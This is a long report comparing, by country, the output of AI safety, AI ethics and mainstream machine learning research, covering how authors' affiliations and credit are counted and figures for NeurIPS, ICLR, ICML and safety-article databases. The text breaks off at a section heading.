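# Where AI safety, AI ethics and machine learning research is done, and why the maps differ

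## What is being compared, and how a researcher's location is counted

Some countries publish most of the research papers on artificial intelligence (AI), others train the people who write them, and others host the companies and foundations that pay for the work. This report compares three research communities. People in mainstream machine learning build and study systems that learn from data. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system). People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency, rights and the social harm that AI systems cause. The communities overlap, and one person can belong to all three.

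### The three communities

Mainstream machine learning here means the research that appears at the field's large general conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). These conferences play the role that journals play in biology. Researchers submit full papers, reviewers reject most of them, and an accepted paper helps a researcher get a degree or a job. NeurIPS accepted 25.6 per cent of submissions in 2022, according to *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. Subjects include neural networks, large language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Authors work at universities and technology companies, often both at once. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*,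 Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) observe that many leading NeurIPS authors hold an academic post and a research position at a major AI company. The conferences also change location. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and spread them over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

AI safety is smaller and harder to define. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how a machine far more capable than people might threaten human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then restated this concern as engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the intended task, and how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism,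 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to give the risk of human extinction very high priority. Current topics include mechanistic interpretability (finding out what the internal parts of a neural network compute) and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. To assemble a body of safety papers for analysis in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to extend an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of it preprints that no journal had reviewed. According to the proposal for *An Alignment Journal*, safety researchers use workshops, technical reports and an online forum, the Alignment Forum, where a few papers attract deep scrutiny and most get little expert review. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system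 to pursue what people intend.) Anyone who counts only conference proceedings will therefore miss a good part of what safety researchers write. The people involved in *The Alignment Journal* give some idea of who employs these researchers. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of a nonprofit, Resolution, and has worked for the UK government's AI Security Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI; Jacob Tsimerman works on OpenAI's safety team and is a professor of mathematics in Toronto.

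AI ethics has more established venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both dating from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES. Typical subjects are racial bias in automated decisions, facial recognition, software that manages workers, and what a person can do after a computer has turned down their application. The field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, so its researchers come from law, philosophy and social science as well as computing. Many work at universities, and others work for advocacy groups, companies or independent bodies such as the Distributed AI Research Institute. Some topics, such as bias and explainability, count as ethics in one database and as safety in another, and researchers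 in the two fields seldom write papers together.

Praas and colleagues report that Chinese and US institutions account for a substantial portion of the authorships at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. AI safety and AI ethics recruit from machine learning, but researchers from China are scarce in their offices, funding programmes and author lists, as are researchers from many other countries where English is not the working language. Yet *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ranks China second in the world by number of AI safety papers. Both observations can be true, provided they rest on different ways of counting.

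### Which country a researcher belongs to

A researcher who grew up in Chengdu, studied in Beijing, took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and now works for a company in San Francisco counts as American in most large databases. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) assigns authors to the country of the institution where they worked at the time of publication, whatever their origin. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of an imaginary professor from Chicago whose papers count for Japan once she moves to the University of Tokyo. This method, called an affiliation count, is the easiest to use because papers list their authors' employers on the first page.

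Papers don't list authors' nationalities, so analysts who want to know where researchers come from usually look up their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call it "a rough proxy for country of origin". Their sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 includes exactly 100 people who had a first degree from China and worked at a US institution. All 100 are counted as American by affiliation but as Chinese by first degree.

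The proxy misclassifies some people, sometimes in predictable ways. For MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), analysts drew 69 names at random from 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and searched for each person's education, preferring the high school where they could find it. A student who left China at 18 for an American college was counted as American unless the analysts found the high school. The loss of such students may have been partly offset, because the analysts also dropped some authors at Chinese institutions when they found no record of their studies.

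Even counting researchers by workplace requires choices. MacroPolo used the location of the employer's headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, counted as American. It also treated institutions with headquarters in Hong Kong as Chinese. The chart of ICLR 2026 papers behind the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) kept Hong Kong separate, and readers on social media argued about whether to add it back. For people with two jobs, Sheehan and Zhuang used the affiliation under which the person published new research, and checked personal websites if the paper listed both. Job changes can also cause errors, because a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to these conferences, can attach an author's current job to every paper they have written. For that reason, the project described in stared's *ICLR 2026 Affiliation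 Dataset* takes employers from the papers themselves.

ETO's summary of safety research adds to the confusion by using the labels "American authors" and "author nationality" for figures based on affiliation. A count of "Chinese authors" based on affiliation leaves out Chinese citizens who work in Californian laboratories.

### How to divide one paper

Suppose that three people write a paper. Lin, the first author, took a first degree in Beijing and works at a university in California. Moore took a first degree in Ohio and works at a university in Texas. Wu studied in Shanghai and works at a university there. So there are three authors, three universities and two countries, and the paper's nationality depends on the rule:

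| Counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One whole credit to each country with any author | 1 | 1 |
| One whole credit to each institution, added up by country | 2 | 1 |
| One credit, in equal parts per author | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One credit, in equal parts per country | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First author's workplace takes all | 1 | 0 |
| Number of authors, by country of first degree | 1 | 2 |
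| First author's country of first degree takes all | 0 | 1 |

If Wu moved to the Shanghai office of an American company, a tally by headquarters would not place Wu in China in any workplace row.

ETO and CSET both use the rule in the top row. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* explains that every country gets full credit because an outsider cannot see how much each co-author did. As a result, the credits add up to more than the number of papers. Ten papers like the one above would give each country ten credits, twenty in total, and each country would have taken part in 100 per cent of the papers. Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports this complaint along with the defence that whole counting measures participation, whereas fractional counting measures contribution.

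The rule in the second row is easy to confuse with ETO's. The ICLR chart in the South China Morning Post gave one full credit to every institution on a paper, so a paper by two universities in Beijing and one in Boston adds two to China's total and one to America's. Under ETO's rule, the same paper adds one to each. Countries whose universities often write papers together therefore do better on the chart. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, the computer scientist who made it, also published a ranking by first author and a fractional ranking that split each paper's credit among its institutions.

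Some of these effects are larger on a single paper than over a country's whole output. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) compares seven rules across the 25 countries with the most publications. Scotland had 15,356 publications with each paper's credit split evenly between countries and 14,500 by first author, a gap of 6 per cent. A country can get more credit under one of these rules on one paper and less on the next, so much of the difference cancels over thousands of papers. The gap between whole and fractional credit cannot cancel, because whole credit gives a country more on every international paper. This is a problem for any comparison of the United States with China, because researchers in the two countries write many papers together.

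### Which papers go into the count

Some analysts count all papers, and others count only those that reviewers rated highly or other researchers cited often. ETO's database lets users switch from all articles to the most-cited 10 per cent from each year. MacroPolo treats any NeurIPS author as being in roughly the top 20 per cent of researchers and maps a separate elite of about 2 per cent. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) separates papers that the organisers picked for a talk, about 4 per cent of the total, from those presented as posters. A country can rank high on one list and lower on the other. Neither list is the correct one, because the full list is a better guide to the size of a workforce and the selective list is a better guide to who does the work that reviewers or other researchers prize.

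Country rankings also depend on how the subject is defined. CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compares AI as a whole with computer vision, robotics and language processing, and the order of the leading countries varies among them. CSET also compared its own results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, and the two disagreed about which country led in machine learning. ASPI had used another database, keyword searches instead of a trained classifier, fractional credit, and a different pool of papers for working out which ones were highly cited. Nobody can tell from the comparison which of these four differences caused the disagreement.

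The boundaries of AI safety are even more contentious. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says that the field has no agreed limits and that ETO deliberately chose broad ones.

Language also affects the counts, because ETO and Our World in Data cover only articles with a title or abstract in English. A Chinese paper with an English abstract can pass that filter, but many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources. ETO attributes this to Chinese policies that have made the data hard to obtain. CSET's earlier work included CNKI, the main Chinese database of scholarly publications, and *Counting AI Research* shows the trends with and without it. Leaving CNKI out can only lower China's total. The effect on China's *share* of safety or ethics research is harder to guess, because it depends on whether authors who write in Chinese choose those topics more or less often than authors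 who write in English.

### Output, membership and influence

Even a perfect count of papers would measure only output, not membership or influence. Membership depends on jobs, grants, shared offices, co-authors and invitations, while influence depends on whom other researchers cite and whom governments and companies consult.

A computer scientist in Hangzhou who studies adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) is doing AI safety research by ETO's definition, and that work adds to China's output even if the scientist has never applied to a safety funder or heard of the Alignment Forum. A grant-maker in London can be close to the centre of the AI safety community without publishing any research.

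Taking part in events is one sign that someone belongs to a field. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) followed earlier meetings in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco, and its programme committee came from Google DeepMind, the University of Illinois and two nonprofits. But attendance depends heavily on where the meeting is held. According to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), Brazil had more participants (377) than Canada at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro, which is unlikely to reflect Brazil's usual share of the field. Co-authorship is a more reliable sign. Roytburg and Miller prefer it to citations because a joint paper shows that people worked together, whereas a citation may mean very little. However, they exclude preprints, so they miss some of the safety researchers who publish mainly online.

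Citations come closer to measuring influence, but researchers in a large country can raise its count by citing one another. An earlier CSET comparison of American and Chinese research therefore counted citations from abroad as well as total citations. Citations are also a poor guide to who gets consulted, since a ministry may seek advice from someone whose papers few people have read. Some work leaves no public record at all. ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never write up what they do, so a safety team inside a company can shape a widely used product without adding a paper to any database.

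### What "non-Anglophone" covers

The word fits China, Germany and Brazil, where machine learning researchers write their conference papers in English but mostly go to school, follow the news and deal with officials in another language. It does not fit India, Kenya or Singapore, where researchers study, write and apply for grants in English, even though most people in India and Kenya, and many in Singapore, grow up speaking another language. If Indian or Kenyan researchers turn out to be scarce in some network, money, visas or recruitment are better first guesses than a language barrier.

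The English-only databases divide countries in much the same way. ETO notes that Chinese is the most common language of academic publishing after English, so China probably loses the most papers to the filter, while Singapore should lose hardly any. "Global South", the usual and disputed name for the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania, groups countries differently. It includes Brazil and Kenya but not Germany. A country's language also doesn't determine which language a researcher from there works in. Lin, in the invented paper above, comes from a non-Anglophone country and works in English every day.

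## Counts of papers at the main machine learning conferences

Researchers at Chinese institutions now write more NeurIPS papers than researchers in any other country. The United States is second, and no other country is close. ICLR is similar, but whether China leads there, and by how much, depends on how papers are counted.

### NeurIPS 2025

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. The simplest count by country is from The Economist, which in 2026 assigned each paper to the country where its first author worked. China had 2,152 first authors and the United States 1,810. South Korea (244), Britain (230) and Germany (210) followed, then Singapore (157), Canada (140) and Switzerland (129). The list totals 5,763, so China's share was about 37 per cent. All of Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, had roughly 910. India had 28, Latin America nine and Africa two. The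 list has no entry for Hong Kong, so China's total probably includes it.

China first led on this measure in 2025. AI World's team analysed every accepted paper and reached the same conclusion using a different method. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has overtaken every other region as the largest contributor and is also growing faster than any of them. It also reports that European laboratories specialise in explainable AI, which includes work on transparency and safety. According to KrASIA, AI World's ranking of institutions put Tsinghua University first and Google second, ahead of Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team took authors' employers from their OpenReview registrations, whereas AI World now uses the affiliations printed on papers. The analysis came out during the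 conference, so few authors would have had time to change jobs.

Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* has larger numbers: 12,046 for China, 9,058 for the United States, 1,120 for South Korea and 1,044 for the United Kingdom. These must be author entries, since there were fewer than 6,000 papers. A person with several papers seems to count several times. The site's data also include 251 rejected submissions, but at six or seven authors each, these would account for some 1,700 entries at most, too few to erase China's lead of almost 3,000.

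China has about 33 per cent more author entries than the United States, but 19 per cent more first authors. Longer author lists on Chinese papers would produce this difference. If that is the cause, first authors are the fairer measure of how many papers each country leads.

### ICLR and ICML

Among the 50 most productive institutions at ICLR 2026, those in mainland China earned 44 per cent of the credits and those in the United States about 32 per cent. The Chinese figure has been widely shared as a percentage of all papers at the conference. According to the South China Morning Post, some readers added Hong Kong's 7.7 per cent and concluded that China had contributed to more than half of all papers. The data do not support that, because they leave out every institution below the top 50. This cutoff excludes more of a country's research if it is spread over many middling universities than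 if it is concentrated in a few very large ones.

Lopushanskyy's fractional ranking, which draws on the full dataset, put mainland China at 28.1 per cent and the United States at 28.3. This ranking both splits credit and uses a different pool of institutions, and the published shares don't separate the two effects. The two countries' shares also add up to only 56 per cent, which leaves a lot for everyone else. Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, points out that some authors list only something like "Department of Computer Science", so many affiliations in the dataset are labelled "Other" instead of with a country. Some of those surely belong to China or the United States. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than the possible error, so the fractional ranking is best read as a tie.

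Sallan counted papers from the previous year's ICLR using Scopus, a commercial database that stores addresses more consistently. Each country listed in a paper's addresses got one credit, and the United States came first, with China second. But Scopus yielded only 504 papers, a small part of the conference, and they may not be typical. According to an opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, American papers at ICLR outnumbered Chinese ones by five to one in 2021, but the two countries were nearly level in 2025.

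ICML has grown even faster than the others. ICML (2026) lists 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers for its July meeting in Seoul, about twice the 12,107 and 3,260 in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. The organisers' fact sheet does not sort papers by country, but Paper Copilot has counts by institution for earlier conferences. Its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* has 580 entries for Google and 363 for Tsinghua, while its figures for NeurIPS in December 2025 are 859 for Tsinghua and 550 for Google. The two conferences attract somewhat different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal in a year and a half.

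A dispute over American sanctions may have changed how many researchers in China submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, so any comparison with earlier years will have to allow for it.

### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

NeurIPS grew from 5,231 participants in 2016 to about 26,000 in 2025, and the mix of participants changed as it grew. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* describes the early part of that change, when the number of authors with a first degree from China rose from about 100 in 2009, or 14 per cent of the total, to nearly 1,000 in 2018, or a quarter. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers accounted for about 25 per cent of the wider group at the 2018 conference but only about 9 per cent of the most elite work.

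MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two groups have since repeated its exercise. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors, and looked up the authors' education. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang began with 25,677 authors and kept the roughly 10,000 whose careers they could follow from first degree to current employer. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own, and the analysts processed them with AI coding tools and human checks.

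| NeurIPS | Source of the figures | Work in the United States | Work in China | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo, in Sheehan and Zhuang | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo, in Sheehan and Zhuang | 42% | 28% | nearly half |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 32% | 37% | 51% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 34% | 41% | 57% |

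The two sources for 2022 differ by four percentage points on the United States' share, so small changes in this table mean little. The fall in that share from 59 per cent to the low thirties in six years is much larger, and it appears with either source.

The six-point gap in the last column may come from how Ma and Yang chose which authors to count. They could include only people with a complete history on OpenReview, which would overstate China's share if researchers trained there fill in their profiles more thoroughly than others do. The Economist's random sample avoids this problem, but people who write a paper together have often studied in the same country, so its 4,000 authors provide less information than 4,000 people picked independently. Somewhat more than half of NeurIPS authors probably took their first degree in China, and about one in eight took it in the United States.

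Most of those Chinese graduates now stay in China. By The Economist's count, the share working there rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. Ma and Yang's figures for 2022 and 2025 are 57 and 69 per cent. The retention rates Ma and Yang give for other places are 89 per cent for the United States, 77 for South Korea and 60 for Europe. Among Chinese researchers with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

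Ma and Yang's shares imply that roughly 19 in 20 researchers in China took their first degree there, while only about a third of those in the United States took theirs in the US. Chinese graduates who stayed in China make up about 39 per cent (57 × 0.69) of all the authors Ma and Yang traced, and everyone who works in China makes up 41 per cent. For the United States, the same calculation gives about 12 per cent (13 × 0.89) out of 34 per cent.

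That is why China can employ the most of these researchers and still lose more than it gains from migration. Among the researchers Ma and Yang studied, China had a net loss of 1,729 and the United States a net gain of 2,145. For every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

Elsewhere in Asia, South Korea's KAIST rose to third place among institutions, behind Peking and Tsinghua, and two Singaporean universities entered the top 20. India's share of the researchers fell by two percentage points. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

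*美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a Washington Post article by Ma, cites an estimate by the data firm Digital Science that China has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States has 14,000. According to The Economist, 47 per cent of the Chinese group are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West, so a headcount overstates how many experienced researchers China has.

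These figures are a baseline for judging the smaller fields. If AI safety researchers were a random sample of NeurIPS authors, about two in five would work in China and more than half would have studied there as undergraduates.

### Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories

In 2019, 27 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China and 31 per cent had an American one. KrASIA quotes a Chinese share of 38 per cent for 2022. The Economist puts the share for 2025 at about 35 per cent, level with American graduates, while Ma and Yang report a rise of four points since 2022, which would mean a little over 40 per cent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research.

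Few established Chinese-trained researchers have left the United States. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 whom MacroPolo had found at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. This is consistent with the growing number of returnees in The Economist's figures, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already at American institutions in 2019, while The Economist's later sample includes younger people who graduated into a much stronger Chinese job market.

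The ten who went back were not a random sample either. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yao Shunyu, who returned more recently, left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

Numbers for individual companies are less complete. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, a leaked staff list described half of the researchers as being from China. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and management staff, and because someone who left China at 18 and studied only in America would count towards Meta's figure but not OpenAI's.

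Staff at these two companies already work in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety field has its offices. If Chinese-born researchers turn out to be scarce in those offices too, distance would not explain the scarcity, though insecure visas might.

Joint papers between American and Chinese institutions are much rarer than these careers would suggest. WIRED, the technology magazine, found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 2.7 per cent, had authors in both countries. That figure looks low, and WIRED may have missed some papers. Sallan's 504 ICLR papers had an average of 1.5 countries each, so international papers are common at these conferences, even allowing for Sallan's counting Hong Kong separately from China. Counting affiliations also misses collaboration inside American universities and companies, which is the more usual way for Chinese and American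 researchers to work together.

### Quality, unpublished work and influence

The conferences' selection of papers for talks favours the United States. At ICLR 2026, by AI World's count, Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of the affiliations on posters and 30 per cent of those on talks, while American institutions had about 30 per cent on posters and 40 per cent on talks. An American affiliation was therefore nearly twice as likely as a Chinese one to be on a talk. *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, by Data Party THU, gives 222 "oral papers" for the United States and 158 for China. These must also be counts of affiliations, because they add up to 380 and only about 200 papers, 4 per cent of some 5,000, were chosen for talks.

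China's shortfall varies by institution. Tsinghua had 19 talks among 331 papers, or nearly 6 per cent, which is above the conference average, so the weaker results must come from other Chinese institutions. There are too few prizes to draw conclusions from. AI World names Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington as leading the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, and two American teams and one European collaboration as leading the three that ICLR honoured in 2026.

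The Economist suggests two reasons why counts of NeurIPS papers may overstate China's share of research. Scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and Chinese companies release more of their work openly, whereas leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. The size of the effect is unknown.

Influence is even harder to judge from an author list, and it can take years to appear. Kaiming He was at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing when he and his co-authors devised ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks that is now used in nearly all generative AI. According to 凤凰网, *Nature* ranks their paper as the most cited of this century. MacroPolo's headquarters rule would count it as an American paper. He now teaches at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

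A country that leads in papers does not necessarily lead in products. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by the South China Morning Post, ranks China ahead in AI papers, citations and patents, but the United States ahead in frontier models and private investment. China also influences American AI work, through software as well as papers. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open models such as Kimi and Qwen, often because they perform well for the price.

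## Counts of papers about AI safety

Although China leads at NeurIPS, American institutions took part in more English-language articles about AI safety between 2019 and 2024, with 11,829 to China's 6,772, according to ETO. ETO defines safety so broadly that these totals include many articles on ordinary reliability and bias. Two narrower counts exist, one of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences and one of Chinese papers on the most capable models, but neither compares countries, so almost everything known about China's share of the field comes from ETO.

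### English-language articles, 2019 to 2024

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 (30%) |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 (16%) |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 (5%) |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 (6%) |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 (2%) |

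ETO's count of AI safety papers covers research on making AI systems do their intended job with "minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This includes work on alignment, monitoring AI systems, explainability, biased training data, resistance to corrupted inputs, and how people interact with software. The count leaves out most work on privacy, research agendas, much policy research, and philosophical argument about what fairness is. An article defending utilitarianism as the right ethics for AI would probably not count, but one on how to make a system follow utilitarian rules probably would.

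The list of companies with the most safety articles gives some idea of what this definition includes. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, has 93 articles and ranks above Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, where the lowest count is 76. Both companies publish a lot of research on their own websites, and ETO's sources may not include it.

CSET staff found the articles by first reading a sample and marking those that fitted the definition. They then assembled simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on the labels to sort the rest. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection they searched. It merges six databases and matches records by details such as title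 and authors, so a preprint and its journal version should normally count once.

ETO warns that its figures are estimates and that the classifier produces some false positives. Errors could distort comparisons between countries if they are more common in some than in others. This might happen because, under ETO's guidelines, an article is less likely to qualify if it presents better benchmark scores as its main achievement. It is not known whether Chinese researchers describe their work on robustness in those terms more often than Americans do, but if they do, ETO will miss a larger share of the Chinese work.

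The six-year totals also understate China's current position, because Chinese output grew much faster. If both countries' output had grown at a steady rate, there would have been about 0.30 Chinese articles for every American one in 2019 and about 0.85 in 2024. But ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, describes an especially big jump in 2023. The later the growth came, the higher the 2024 ratio must be, so the two countries may have been about level by then.

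ETO's successive editions do not reliably show how fast the American share has fallen, because some of the decline must come from changes to the data. The American share was 40 per cent for 2017–2022, 30 per cent for 2018–2023 and 21 per cent in the current edition, while China's was 12 per cent every time. Thirty per cent of the roughly 45,000 articles in the previous edition is 13,500, more than the 11,829 American articles in the current one. Moving the window forward a year replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the total for a country whose output was growing. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the organisation revised its records of where authors work between the two editions.

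### Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a definition of AI safety much closer to this report's. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019 to sort each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Explainability counted as reliability, so much of what ETO calls safety would fall under reliability or ethics here.

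| Conference year | Safety as a share of all papers | Number of safety papers | Number of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The total from 2019 to 2024 is 585 papers, about 1% of the roughly 56,000 articles that ETO's percentages imply for the same years. Much of the difference is because ETO also covers journals, preprints and hundreds of smaller conferences.

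The rise from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent probably overstates how much interest in safety has grown. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic between 2020 and 2022, yet the classifier found only 105 safety papers in those three years. The conferences published far more robustness papers than that, so the classifier must have put most of them in another class. The same research might well count as safety today if it tested a chatbot instead of an image classifier. But the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and has nearly tripled again since, which is hard to explain by changes in vocabulary alone.

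The post gives no breakdown by country. Its analysis of institutions searches only for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text, 804 had no confirmed link to any of them, a share that has grown since 2019. A safety paper from Zhejiang University without such a link would be counted but not identified as Chinese. Countries could be added, because every entry links to the paper's page on OpenReview, and a separate dataset already has the printed affiliations for ICLR 2026. Until somebody combines them, the data can't show whether Chinese institutions produced a tenth or two-fifths of the 999 papers from 2026.

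This count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are about control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Five are about model organisms, models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. Both topics are established in the Bay Area and London, so a country breakdown of the conference papers would probably understate the American and British contribution.

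### Chinese papers on frontier models

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, collects Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. For its May 2024 report, it counted preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and found nearly 15 a month. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), that edition has about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026.

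Two single months are weak evidence of a trend, because chance alone can easily move a monthly count of this size by six or seven papers and researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines. The rise from 15 to 57 in about two years is much too large for either to explain, though Concordia may also have become better at finding papers.

Fifteen papers a month is 180 a year. If Chinese output grew steadily, ETO's data imply roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024, so papers on frontier models made up less than a tenth of China's safety research, broadly defined, that year. The proportion is probably higher now.

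Concordia tracks only Chinese work, so the American share is unknown, and the 57 papers a month could be a large or a small part of the world's research on frontier safety. Selecting the papers also involves judging how much the Chinese authors contributed, while ETO gives a country full credit for a single co-author. Counting frontier safety papers by ETO's rule would presumably raise the number.

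### China's weight in safety and in AI as a whole

ETO's data contain 0.57 Chinese safety articles for every American one. Papers at NeurIPS 2025 had 1.19 Chinese first authors for every American one. The first ratio is 0.48 times the second, so China's output relative to the United States is about half as large in safety research as in mainstream machine learning.

This figure is rough because the two ratios measure different things. The ETO ratio covers 2019 to 2024, while the NeurIPS ratio covers a single conference in 2025, by which time China had had several years of faster growth. ETO credits every country with an author on the paper, while the NeurIPS ratio credits only the first author's country. ETO also includes papers from venues that are much easier to get into than NeurIPS.

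Using only ETO's data avoids these mismatches. For AI as a whole, ETO counts 459,932 Chinese articles and 261,681 American ones over the same years and by the same rule.

| What is compared | Chinese per American paper, safety | Chinese per American paper, AI | Safety ratio divided by AI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO safety articles and NeurIPS 2025 first authors | 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| ETO, all articles, 2019–2024 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.33 |
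| ETO, most-cited tenth, 2019–2024 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| ETO, 2024 only, assuming steady growth | 0.85 | 2.17 | 0.39 |

The second row is the cleanest comparison, but its AI total includes much applied work. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, has 1,834 AI articles, more than Meta. Papers on forecasting electricity demand rarely concern safety in ETO's sense, so including them makes China's safety share smaller than it would be for machine learning research alone. Restricting the comparison to highly cited articles removes some of this work and raises the result to 0.40. A fair estimate of China's relative weight is between a third and a half. Assuming steady growth, it rose from 0.23 in 2019 to 0.39 in 2024.

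In the United States, 4.5 per cent of AI articles are about safety, compared with 1.5 per cent in China. The share is also low in Japan, at 1.6 per cent, and in India, where researchers write in English, at 1.2 per cent. An explanation that applies only to China would not account for the Japanese and Indian figures. Germany's share, at 3.9 per cent, is higher than Britain's, at 3.2 per cent.

The United States publishes more than China on AI in medicine as well as on AI safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives American institutions 21 per cent of articles on medical AI and Chinese institutions 15 per cent, a Chinese-to-American ratio of 0.71. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, China is slightly ahead. China's output relative to America's is lower in safety than in either of these fields, but it is much closer to the level in medicine than to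 the level in AI as a whole.

The Chinese journals missing from ETO's sources could change these numbers. To match the American total, China would need another 5,000 or so safety articles over the six years, equal to three-quarters of what it published in English. That seems like a lot, but ETO's data cannot rule it out. Safety's share of China's AI papers would rise only if more than 1.5 per cent of the missing AI papers were about safety.

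### How central the Chinese papers are

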